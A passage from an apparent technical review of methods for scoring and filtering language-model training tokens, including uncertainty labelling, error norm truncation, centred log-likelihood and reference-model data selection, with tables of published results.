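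### Comparing with a larger model

A larger model can help separate open contexts from unlearned facts. It has usually learned more, so it should predict many facts that a smaller model doesn't know, but an open context stays open however much a model learns. Ahdritz and colleagues used this idea to label the uncertainty of small models.

They ran pairs of models, one small and one large from the same family, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a model that had memorised an article would be confident even where many continuations were plausible. They selected tokens where the small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if the large model's entropy was also between 2 and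 3 bits. The words that only the large model predicted confidently tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms.

Ahdritz and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the label from the small model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They trained the classifier on activations from Wikipedia text. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric one, so guessing gives 0.5.

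| Small and large model | Test text | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 | 86% |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 85% |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 | 79% |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 80% |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Code | 0.82 | 75% |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | European Parliament | 0.79 | 71% |

Using a cut-off on the small LLaMA model's entropy gave an AUC of only 0.54 on Wikipedia, so the model's activations contain a good deal of information about what is knowable that is missing from its entropy.

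The test behind the table's accuracies was easier than real filtering because it left out tokens where the large model's entropy fell between the two groups. When Ahdritz and colleagues included every token and set the boundary at 1 bit, accuracy fell to about 75 per cent for the 7B and 65B pair. The test sets also had equal numbers of both labels. In ordinary text one label may be much rarer, and a larger share of the tokens the classifier assigns to it would then be wrong.

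They also proposed the in-context learning test, which needs no second model. It takes a prompt such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", adds one of the model's likely next tokens, and then repeats the original prompt after a document separator. The model then predicts the next token again, with a possible answer now in its context. The test does this for several candidate tokens and records the lowest entropy among the new predictions. The idea is that a model which lacks a fact will copy the suggested answer, so its entropy will fall, while in an open context it will still spread its probability over many continuations.

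The test worked in an artificial setting, where a small model learned some questions with fixed answers and others with random ones. The model copied suggested answers only for the questions with fixed answers. On real text, the test's AUC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the models' original entropy. But the test is too unreliable a basis for deleting data, because it failed on Pythia models, where the AUC was 0.53 or 0.54, and it depended on the separating marker. Without the marker, the AUC for LLaMA 7B fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

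To judge whether a piece of training text is correct, a developer needs the larger model's probability for the target token as well as its entropy. If the larger model confidently predicts the target, the smaller one probably hadn't learned it, and the text should stay. If it confidently predicts something else, a person should read the text. If it is also uncertain, the context may allow many continuations, or neither model may have learned the fact.

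Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge make some of their labels wrong. A better large model would reduce that problem, but it may also have memorised more text. They tried to build a test with known answers from Wikidata, a database of facts. They wanted to pair questions that have one answer, such as who wrote a particular book, with questions that have many, such as naming a book by a given author, but they couldn't produce a varied enough set of prompts. Their accuracies therefore measure agreement with a larger model, whose predictions may differ from the true distribution.

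Another way to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty is to disturb one model repeatedly. Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, ran each model 100 times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, at a rate of 10 per cent. If $p_k$ is the prediction in run $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, their estimates are

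$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = \operatorname{mean}_k H(p_k), \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = H(\bar p) - \operatorname{mean}_k H(p_k)$$

If every run gives each of two words a probability of 50 per cent, the aleatoric estimate is 0.69 and the epistemic estimate is 0. If half the runs give the first word a probability of 100 per cent and the rest give the second word 100 per cent, the aleatoric estimate is 0 and the epistemic estimate is 0.69.

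On Alpaca, the epistemic estimate correlated more strongly with loss than with entropy, and the aleatoric estimate correlated more strongly with entropy. This suggests that a high loss often marks something the model has yet to learn, which is a reason to keep the token. But the estimates only measure how much predictions change under dropout, so they can miss errors the model makes consistently.

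Liu and colleagues also tested high-loss tokens directly by fine-tuning models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on only the quarter of tokens with the highest loss. On questions like those in Alpaca, a judge model preferred these models' answers to those of ordinarily fine-tuned models. But the models overfit and got worse at other tasks. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a second training objective, which kept the model's predictions on the remaining tokens close to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. If most of the high-loss tokens had been errors, training on them alone should have made the answers worse.

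*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of one model's answers from the raw scores of a second, proxy model, before they are converted to probabilities. The overall size of these scores is extra information, because probabilities depend only on the differences between them. However, ordinary log loss also depends only on the differences, so the overall size isn't guaranteed to reflect what a model knows.

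### Separating errors from valid disagreement

It takes human judgement to decide whether an improbable choice is wrong, because none of these checks can settle it. One annotator's objection isn't enough, since people can disagree for good reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for separating errors from valid disagreement in natural language inference. In this task, annotators read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it undecided.

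Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could choose more than one label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, though two of the other three accepted it. The label "undecided" remained valid because the first statement doesn't give a maximum price. By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (14.7 per cent) were errors. Pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels, so much of the disagreement was legitimate.

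Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various methods ranked the errors above the valid labels. The likelihood-based method, Datamaps, trained a small language model on the labels and ranked them by the average probability the model gave each one during training.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Average probability during training | 22.8% | 24 |
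| GPT-4, which also saw the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
| Approval by the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |
| Annotator count, with ties broken by average probability | 50.4% | – |

Low probability identified invalid labels better than chance, but about three-quarters of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect were valid. Roughly half of the 100 were valid labels for pairs with more than one right answer, a weakness likelihood filters also have in open contexts. Probability was more useful when combined with human labels. Using average probability to break ties in the annotator count gave the best result, so the score contained information that the count lacked.

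This experiment used a classification task with only three labels, so annotators could consider every possible answer. The figures can't be applied to web text because nobody can list every valid way to continue a sentence, but the two-round procedure could be adapted to a sample of flagged passages.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same dataset to study why annotators differ. They considered difficult examples, lasting differences between annotators (such as expertise), and temporary lapses (such as tiredness). One difficult example is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be the talker. Using a statistical model, they found evidence of all three causes. A developer who checks flagged text should therefore have more than one person read each passage, and give some passages to the same reader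 twice.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to replace the annotators with language models, which wrote explanations for each label and then scored them. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt beat Datamaps, with an average precision of 26.8 per cent. The models dated from 2024, so this result doesn't show what current models can do.

Zuo and colleagues also removed suspected errors from the annotators' original labels and trained two small classifiers on the rest. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the classifiers predicted the votes of 100 crowd workers on other pairs.

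| Training labels | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.584 | 0.625 |
| Without errors that annotators identified | 0.550 | 0.613 |
| Without errors that language models identified | 0.586 to 0.642 | 0.629 to 0.676 |

Removing labels that the annotators themselves had withdrawn made both classifiers worse, while removing labels that the language models rejected made both better. But the language models' deletions also usually made results worse on a second measure, the distance between the predicted and actual shares of votes. Deleting even carefully checked errors may therefore not improve a model, so it is still worth testing the deletions on small models.

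## Correcting the score for entropy with one model

The loss uses only the probability of the target token. The probabilities of the other tokens show whether the model spread the remaining probability over many alternatives or put nearly all of it on one. Two scores use this information, and both need very little extra computation because they come from the same pass through the text as the loss.

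One is the error norm, the Euclidean distance between the predicted distribution $p$ and the target vector $e_y$ (1 for the target token $y$, 0 elsewhere):

$$\|p-e_y\|_2=\sqrt{(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i^2}$$

The other is the centred log-likelihood, the log-probability of the target token plus the entropy of the prediction:

$$\varphi=\log p_y+H(p)$$

This equals the entropy minus the loss. It is 0 when the loss is exactly the average that the model's own prediction implies, and negative when the target token is more surprising than that. Three invented cases show how the scores differ:

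| Target token | Loss | Entropy | Error norm | Centred log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.05, one of 20 equally likely words | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Probability 0.05, one rival at 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.34 | −2.80 |
| Probability 0.0001, 20 equally likely rivals | 9.21 | 3.00 | 1.02 | −6.21 |

The top row could be a valid word in an open context, and the middle row a word that conflicts with a confident prediction. They have the same loss, but both new scores separate them. The bottom row could be a scrambled word where many ordinary words would have fitted. Its loss is by far the highest, and the centred log-likelihood also ranks it as the worst. But its error norm is close to the valid word's, and with 20 equally likely alternatives it could never exceed 1.025, however improbable the target became. A filter based on the error norm would therefore miss many wrong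 words in open contexts that a filter based on the loss would catch.

When a model confidently predicts a different word from the one in the text, neither score shows whether the text is wrong. Li and colleagues, who developed Error Norm Truncation, give the example of a text that calls Baltimore the capital of Maryland when the model predicts "Annapolis". But a correct article about a company's new director could produce the same scores if the director was appointed after the model's training data ends, because the model would still predict the old name.

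### Error Norm Truncation

Error Norm Truncation trains a model with the ordinary loss but leaves out the tokens with the highest error norms at each step, while keeping the other tokens in the same sentence. The fraction variant drops the 10 per cent of tokens in each batch with the highest error norms. The threshold variant drops every token whose error norm is above a fixed value. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 1.35, 1.38 and 1.4 and reported the best result.

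These thresholds are close to the maximum of $\sqrt2$, or 1.414, which a token reaches only if the model puts all its probability on one wrong alternative. By the formula, an error norm above 1.35 requires a target probability below about 4.5 per cent and a single wrong alternative with at least 90 per cent. An error norm above 1.4 requires a target probability below about 1 per cent and a wrong alternative with at least 98 per cent. Even the confident conflict in the table, with an error norm of 1.34, would be kept under all three thresholds.

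The fraction variant always drops a tenth of the tokens, even when the data is clean, while the threshold variant drops only those that conflict with a very confident prediction.

They also differ at the start of training. An untrained model gives every token a tiny probability, so every error norm is close to 1 and the threshold variant drops nothing. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, the largest error norms rose as the model learned, and they judged that it could start to detect noise after about 500 updates. The threshold variant therefore doesn't need a separate warm-up, but loss truncation does. The fraction variant lacks this protection if a developer switches it on from the first update.

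The error norm is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the model's output scores, so it also measures how strongly an example pushes on those scores during training. In the top two rows of the table, the update pushes the target token's score up with the same strength, 0.95, but it affects the rivals differently. For the valid word, it pushes 19 rivals down with a strength of 0.05 each, which adds little to the length, while for the confident conflict it pushes a single rival down with a strength of 0.95.

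Error Norm Truncation therefore drops the tokens that would change the model's output scores most. This protects the model if those tokens are errors, but it also removes the strongest corrections to the model's mistakes. Li and colleagues took the measure from research on dataset pruning, which used it to find *important* training examples. There, the length of the gradient sets an upper limit on how much removing an example can affect the training loss.

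### Tests on noisy translations and other text

To test the fraction variant, Li and colleagues added noise to a million English–French sentence pairs. In one experiment the noise was English sentences copied in place of translations, and in the other it was translations with shuffled words. They measured noise as a percentage of the clean data, so after adding 50 per cent, a third of the final training set is noise. The figures are BLEU scores.

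| Noise added | None | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied sentences** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 36.5 | 34.9 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
| Loss truncation | 36.5 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| TaiLr | 36.6 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Error Norm Truncation | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| **Shuffled words** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 36.5 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 35.5 |
| Error Norm Truncation | 36.7 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 36.4 |

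When the training data contained the most copies, Error Norm Truncation recovered about half of the quality that ordinary training lost. It probably helped by dropping the first, improbable tokens of each copy, from which the model learns to start copying.

With 10 per cent copying, however, Error Norm Truncation scored 1.6 points below ordinary training, and the other two methods also did worse than it. Li and colleagues don't explain this result. The result matters because Ott and colleagues' count of copies showed that natural data is closer to this end of the table. Shuffled words did much less harm, so the methods had less to recover.

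The next results come from datasets without added noise. One model translated from English into eight languages. For summarization, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5-small and BART-base, on news articles.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | TaiLr | Error Norm, fraction | Error Norm, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, perplexity (lower is better) | 25.88 | 24.64 | 25.62 | 24.50 | 24.30 |
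| Translation, BLEU | 30.1 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Summaries by T5, ROUGE-L | 39.04 | 39.05 | 38.33 | 39.57 | 39.27 |
| Summaries by BART, ROUGE-L | 40.36 | 40.44 | 39.07 | 40.72 | 40.54 |

Error Norm Truncation was best in every row, but the gains are small, and on two other ROUGE measures BART did slightly better with ordinary training. The largest improvement was 1.58 points of perplexity. Loss truncation achieved 1.24 of those points without using the rest of the predicted distribution, so using it added little. Dropping the hardest tokens may have helped by reducing memorisation rather than by removing errors, because GPT-2 Large trained on the same 100 million tokens five times.

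Li and colleagues compared the error norm with the loss more directly in a pruning experiment. They removed whole sentence pairs from translation data for four languages and trained on the rest. Training on all the data gave a BLEU score of 34.4.

| Pairs removed | At random | Highest loss | Highest error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| 40% | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| 60% | 30.6 | 32.2 | 33.1 |

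At 20 and 40 per cent, choosing sentences by their loss was hardly better than choosing them at random, while choosing by error norm was better at every level. On this data, the error norm identified sentences that the model did not need, but removing them improved on training with everything by at most 0.1 points.

In the last test, Li and colleagues took the 300 Gigaword headlines that Kang and Hashimoto had checked, marked the exact tokens that the article didn't support, and scored every token with BART-large. The error norms of supported and unsupported tokens overlapped less than their losses did. This is the most relevant evidence for someone who wants to find errors, but they present it only as a pair of histograms and don't report what share of flagged tokens were unsupported. Headlines also suit the method, because the article usually leaves few valid choices for a name or a date.

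### Why squaring the probabilities matters

Li and colleagues justify the error norm with total variation distance, the measure behind loss truncation and TaiLr. They argue that a high error norm indicates a large total variation distance between the prediction and the target vector, whereas a high loss doesn't necessarily do so. But the distance to a target vector is very simple:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,e_y)=\tfrac12\Big((1-p_y)+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\Big)=1-p_y$$

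The total variation distance depends only on the target token's probability, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the loss. Li and colleagues prove essentially this in an appendix, where they show that tokens with equal loss also have an equal sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. Total variation therefore can't explain why the error norm did better than the loss.

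The advantage has to come from squaring the probabilities. Expanding the formula gives

$$\|p-e_y\|_2^2=1-2p_y+\sum_i p_i^2$$

The last term is 1 if the model assigns all its probability to one token and 0.05 if it divides that probability equally among 20. It is the reciprocal of $N_2$, which *LP-SFT* uses to count candidate tokens. Two tokens with the same loss can therefore have different error norms, but the larger norm is at most about 1.41 times the smaller.

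The formula also explains why the error norm is weak in open contexts. It uses the target's probability rather than its logarithm, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the squared norm by only about 0.02, while the loss rises by 4.6. The error norm mainly measures how confident the model was in another token and retains little information about how improbable the target was.

### Centred log-likelihood as a statistical test

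Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, present the centred log-likelihood as a test of where a token came from. Under one hypothesis, the token is a random draw from the model's own prediction $p$. Under the other, it comes from some different distribution $q$. Their framework, Distribution Discriminant Theory, judges a score $S$ by its signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(S)=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid q]-\mathbb{E}[S\mid p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(S\mid p)}$$

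The numerator is large if the two sources have very different average scores, and the denominator is large if scores vary a lot even among the model's own tokens.

They prove that, of all the quantities one could compute from the predicted distribution and add to $\log p_y$, the entropy gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio. The proof splits the variance of the log-probability into a part that comes from the random draw of $y$ within each context and a part that comes from differences in entropy between contexts. Adding the entropy removes the second part.

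For example, suppose the entropy is 0.2 in half of all contexts and 3.0 in the other half, and the log-probability has a variance of 1 within each context. The differences in entropy add 1.96, so the plain log-probability has a total variance of 2.96. The centred score has a variance of 1, so its signal-to-noise ratio is almost three times as high.

The proof relies on the fact that a random draw from the model's prediction has an average centred log-likelihood of zero in every context:

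$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log p_y+H(p)]=-H(p)+H(p)=0$$

The average is therefore zero for both a poem and a legal contract if the model wrote them by sampling from its full distribution. The correction removes differences in entropy between genres, which averaging the loss over a document does not.

The zero mean also limits how far a long text's total can fall by chance. If a model writes 900 tokens, each with a score variance of 1, and scores beyond ±10 are clipped to ±10, a bound in the paper shows that the total has at most a 1.7 per cent chance of falling below −100, an average of −0.11 per token.

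### Foreign text with a good score

For text from another source, Zhang and colleagues state that the average centred log-likelihood is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. If so, it could never be positive, and it would fall further the more the source differed from the model. Direct algebra gives a different result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p_y]+H(p)=H(p)-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The stated result leaves out $H(p)-H(q)$, the entropy of the model's prediction minus that of the text. The paper's appendix derives the full expression and adds the missing condition that the average is negative only if the divergence is larger than this difference. The appendix assumes this is usually true of foreign text.

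The condition fails for very predictable text. Suppose a model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.5 after "The food was", and its prediction has an entropy of 1.04, as in the earlier example. A source that always writes "delicious" has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.69 from the model. Its average score is 1.04 − 0.69 = +0.35, although the stated result would give −0.69. A source that always picks the model's most probable token can never have a negative average. Repetitive text can therefore score well by this measure too, so a developer still needs a separate check for it.

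The theorem about signal-to-noise ratios still holds after this correction. If the contexts are the same under both hypotheses, the numerator is the same for every score the theorem covers, and adding the entropy only reduces the denominator. But the numerator can be zero even when $q$ and $p$ differ, in which case the score gives no signal on average.

That is roughly what happens with ordinary human text and a well-calibrated model. Calibration makes the model's average loss on such text equal its average entropy, so the average centred log-likelihood is zero even if the model has much left to learn. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe the entropy of an accurate base model (one without instruction tuning) as starting close to its loss on human text. The entropy drifts upwards as the model continues from its own output, but this doesn't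 happen when the model scores data, because it reads only the given text.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy and raises its loss on human text. Both changes reduce the centred log-likelihood, so a developer who scores human writing with a chat model should expect negative averages even for good text. This is a reason to prefer a base model.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the sum of the squares of an equation's solutions. The model made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic, and its answer had an average score of +0.04. The correct solution in the dataset, which was short and used a more elegant method, scored −0.25.

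They saw the same pattern on questions that this model had failed in all eight attempts. They had the model rewrite the correct solutions in its own words, using a technique they call Hinted Decoding. The model predicts each token twice, first given the correct answer and then without it, and the two predictions are mixed. The second prediction gets more weight the less certain the first is, and a setting $\beta$ controls how strongly.

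| Source of the solutions | Correct | Average centred log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the answer in view | 100% | −0.113 |
| Hinted Decoding, $\beta=3$ | 95.8% | −0.058 |
| Hinted Decoding, $\beta=5$ | 70.8% | −0.016 |
| Hinted Decoding, $\beta=10$ | 54.2% | +0.048 |
| Model alone, temperature 0.7 | 0% | +0.012 |
| Model alone, temperature 0.1 | 0% | +0.067 |

A lower temperature makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often, which raised the average score, as expected from the algebra. The wrong solutions all had positive averages, while the source that was always correct had the lowest average. The choice of questions exaggerates this pattern, since the model was almost certain to get them wrong on its own. Still, a high score clearly means that text resembles what the model would write, not that it is correct.

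Many low-scoring tokens also reflect style. When Zhang and colleagues compared datasets with models' own answers, most tokens had similar scores and a few outliers accounted for the difference. They attribute these outliers to style, which they say appears in places such as conjunctions and transitional words.

### Fine-tuning with the centred score

Zhang and colleagues use the score in a fine-tuning method called In-Distribution Finetuning (IDFT). It multiplies the loss of each target token by a weight:

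$$w=p_y^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=e^{-\varphi}$$

When $\varphi=0$, the exponent is 1 and the weight is $p_y$, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. A negative score makes the exponent larger and the weight smaller, so the model learns less from tokens that conflict with its prediction. A positive score brings the weight closer to 1. The method only partly corrects for entropy, because a valid but improbable word in an open context still gets a small weight.

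They fine-tuned two models on solutions to mathematics problems and searched separately for each method's best learning rate. The separate searches matter because weights below 1 have much the same effect as a lower learning rate. The figures are average scores on ten benchmarks, eight of them mathematical.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 38.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 38.8 |
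| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 42.5 | 46.6 |
| IDFT | 45.1 | 48.0 |

Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from weighting by probability, which Dynamic Fine-Tuning already does. The entropy correction adds 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. One benchmark, SAT mathematics, accounts for nearly half of the smaller model's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. On the two general benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average by 1.2 points for both models, while IDFT lowered it by 0.4 and 0.1.

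IDFT helped less consistently when Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions rewritten with Hinted Decoding. On competition problems, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.8 points for a base model but was 0.4 points worse for the instruction-tuned version. This makes sense if IDFT works mainly by protecting a model from unfamiliar text, because the rewriting had already removed much of that text.

They also tried a plain cut-off, training only on tokens whose centred log-likelihood was above a fixed value. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

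| Keep tokens above | Qwen Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 52.7 | 55.7 |
| −5 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| −10 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

The middle cut-off was best for both models. In the three-case example, it would keep the confident conflict, at −2.80, and drop the wrong word in the open context, at −6.21. Where the model is almost certain of another word, a token falls below −5 only if its probability is under about 0.7 per cent. The result suggests that many moderately surprising tokens are worth learning from and that the extreme ones cause the problems. But the table has no row for training without a cut-off, so it doesn't show how much dropping tokens helped.

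### Dividing by the expected spread

A centred log-likelihood of −2.8 is more unusual in some contexts than in others, because the log-probabilities of a model's own random draws vary more in some contexts. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, allow for this by dividing by the standard deviation. If the same model supplies all the probabilities, their score for a passage is

$$d=\frac{\sum_t\varphi_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

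where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the log-probability at position $t$ when the token is a random draw from the model's prediction.

Bao and colleagues built the score to detect machine-written text, and their results show how much correcting for entropy improves detection. They compared human passages with passages from five models and used AUC to measure how well each score separated human from machine text, where guessing gives 0.5.

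| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.505 |
| Log-probability | 0.868 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 |

Entropy alone is useless here, but adding it to the log-probability gives a much better score than either. Dividing by the standard deviation gave a smaller improvement, about 10 per cent in relative terms according to Bao and colleagues. These results are the strongest experimental support for correcting the log-probability for entropy, although they concern the origin of text rather than its quality.

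Human passages typically scored close to 0 and machine passages about 3. Random draws from the scoring model's full distribution would also average 0, so the machine passages must have leaned towards probable tokens more than such draws do. A filter that keeps the highest scores would therefore select machine-written text over human writing. Bao and colleagues warn that detectors of this kind may mistake non-native speakers' English for machine text more often than native speakers' English.

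Another version, Min-K%++, computes $\varphi_t/\sigma_t$ for each token separately and averages the lowest few per cent (*Gap-K%*, 2026). It was designed to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) explains that training on a text raises its score. If a developer scores text with a model that has already trained on it, the score may therefore reflect the model's memory, and bad text that the model has memorised can look normal.

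*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the centred log-likelihood by the entropy and calls the result the Relative Surprisal Index. If the model's output score for the target token rises slightly, the error norm shrinks at a relative rate of $p_y$, and the entropy at a relative rate of $p_y$ times the index. When the index is negative, the entropy grows, so learning a surprising token makes the model less certain at first.

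Lv and colleagues use the index in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at problems. They keep only tokens whose index lies in a range around zero, which improved accuracy on competition mathematics by 2 to 3 percentage points over a standard method. The model itself generated these tokens, so the gain isn't evidence about errors in human text.

The choice of divisor matters a great deal for single tokens:

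| Target token | Centred | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid word in an open context | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Confident conflict | −2.80 | −4.4 | −14.1 |
| Wrong word in an open context | −6.21 | −100 | −2.1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the wrong word in the open context look far worse than the confident conflict, while dividing by the entropy reverses the order. The valid word's standardised score is undefined because all 20 options have the same probability, which makes the standard deviation zero. Fast-DetectGPT largely avoids this problem by summing the variances over a whole passage before dividing. For single tokens, the undivided centred log-likelihood is safer because a very small divisor can't inflate it.

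## Cancelling entropy by comparing two models

Both corrections in the previous section rely on the model's own prediction, which looks the same whether the context is open or the model hasn't learned a fact. A second model can help separate these cases, because the entropy of the text is the same whichever model scores it and so cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's.

### Why subtraction removes the entropy

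Suppose that two models, $A$ and $B$, score text that follows the distribution $q$. Each model's average loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's own error, so the difference is

$$\big[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,A)\big]-\big[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,B)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,A)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,B)$$

$H(q)$ cancels, and nobody has to estimate it. If $A$ is the model in training and $B$ is a reference model, a positive difference means that $B$ predicts the text better, so $A$ probably still has something to learn from it. Three invented cases illustrate this:

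| Target token | Loss under $A$ | Loss under $B$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid word, one of 20 that both models consider equally likely | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Scrambled word, probability 0.0001 under both models | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Fact that only $B$ has learned | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The valid word and the unlearned fact have the same loss under $A$, but the difference separates them. However, the valid word and the scrambled word now both score 0, as would a word that both models predict with certainty. The difference therefore measures how much $A$ could still learn from the text, not whether the text is wrong.

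The entropy cancels only on average, so the score of a single token is still noisy. Suppose writers choose evenly among 20 words and $B$ predicts exactly that, but $A$ gives ten of the words a probability of 0.08 each and the other ten 0.02 each. The average difference is 0.22, which is $A$'s error, but the difference on a single token is either −0.47 or +0.92, depending on which word the writer chose. Over 900 such tokens, chance would typically move the average by only 0.02.

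### Finding text from a chosen domain

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, used this subtraction to pick sentences that suit a particular domain. They trained one model on in-domain text $I$ and another on a random sample of a general corpus $N$, then scored each sentence $s$ by the difference in average loss per word:

$$H_I(s)-H_N(s)$$

They kept the sentences that scored below a cut-off. Bayes' rule justifies this. If part of the general corpus is just like the in-domain text, the probability that a sentence belongs to that part is proportional to $P(s\,|\,I)/P(s\,|\,N)$. The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the sentence's length. Without the division, the log ratio depended almost entirely on length, and selection was not significantly better than random.

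In their test, the in-domain text was the proceedings of the European Parliament and the general corpus was 3.4 billion tokens of news. A model trained on all the news had a perplexity of 135 on held-out parliamentary text. Training only on news sentences with a low loss under the parliamentary model reduced this to 124 at best, using 36 per cent of the news. Selecting sentences by the difference between the two models' losses reduced it to 101, using less than 7 per cent. A sentence can have a low loss under the parliamentary model only because it is easy to predict, and subtracting the general model's loss corrects for that.

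*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017) says the method is very effective and takes little compute, but lists several faults. If the two corpora come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the method can't rank them. The selected sentences may not cover the whole domain, and developers can find the right cut-off only by trying several. The method also tends to favour sentences made up of a single very common word, and long sentences full of unknown words.

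### Choosing examples that a model can still learn

Moore and Lewis's score stays the same throughout training. RHO-LOSS, a method from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, instead updates the score as the model learns. It aims to pick the example that would most improve the model's predictions on held-out data. If $D$ is the data the model has already seen, $D_{\text{ho}}$ the held-out data and $y$ a candidate example, Bayes' rule gives

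$$\log p(D_{\text{ho}}\,|\,D,y)=\log p(D_{\text{ho}}\,|\,D)+\log p(y\,|\,D,D_{\text{ho}})-\log p(y\,|\,D)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The best candidate is therefore the one whose loss would fall most if the model also knew the held-out data. Computing this exactly would require constant retraining, so Mindermann and colleagues replace the middle term with the prediction of a small reference model, trained once on the held-out data alone:

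$$\text{score}=L_{\text{current}}(y)-L_{\text{held-out}}(y)$$

At each step, the program draws 320 examples at random and trains on the 32 with the highest scores. The approximations are rough, and on handwritten digits the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from a much more exact version that needs much more computation.

Most of the tests used image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Clothing-1M contains a million pictures of clothes from the web, many of them mislabeled. The table gives final accuracy.

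| Examples chosen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise | Clothing-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87% | 85% | 70% |
| Highest current loss | 90% | 28% | 65% |
| Lowest loss under the reference model | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Largest difference (RHO-LOSS) | 91% | 91% | 72% |

Training on the examples with the highest loss worked well on clean labels but badly on noisy ones, because it picked mostly mislabelled examples. This supports the idea that a high loss can indicate errors. Choosing the examples with the lowest loss under a separate model, which is a likelihood filter, did 22 to 27 points worse than choosing at random. It avoids noise but keeps selecting examples that the model being trained has already learned. Likelihood filters for text usually keep far more than a tenth of the data, so they should do less damage.

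Mindermann and colleagues also trained on 60,000 generated digits that each had more than one plausible label, the closest image equivalent of an open context. Selecting examples by high loss worked less well on these than on ordinary digits, but RHO-LOSS still worked well. The reference model doesn't have to be trained on clean data for this, because held-out examples don't help it predict a random error or a random choice between valid labels.

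### Small models against large ones

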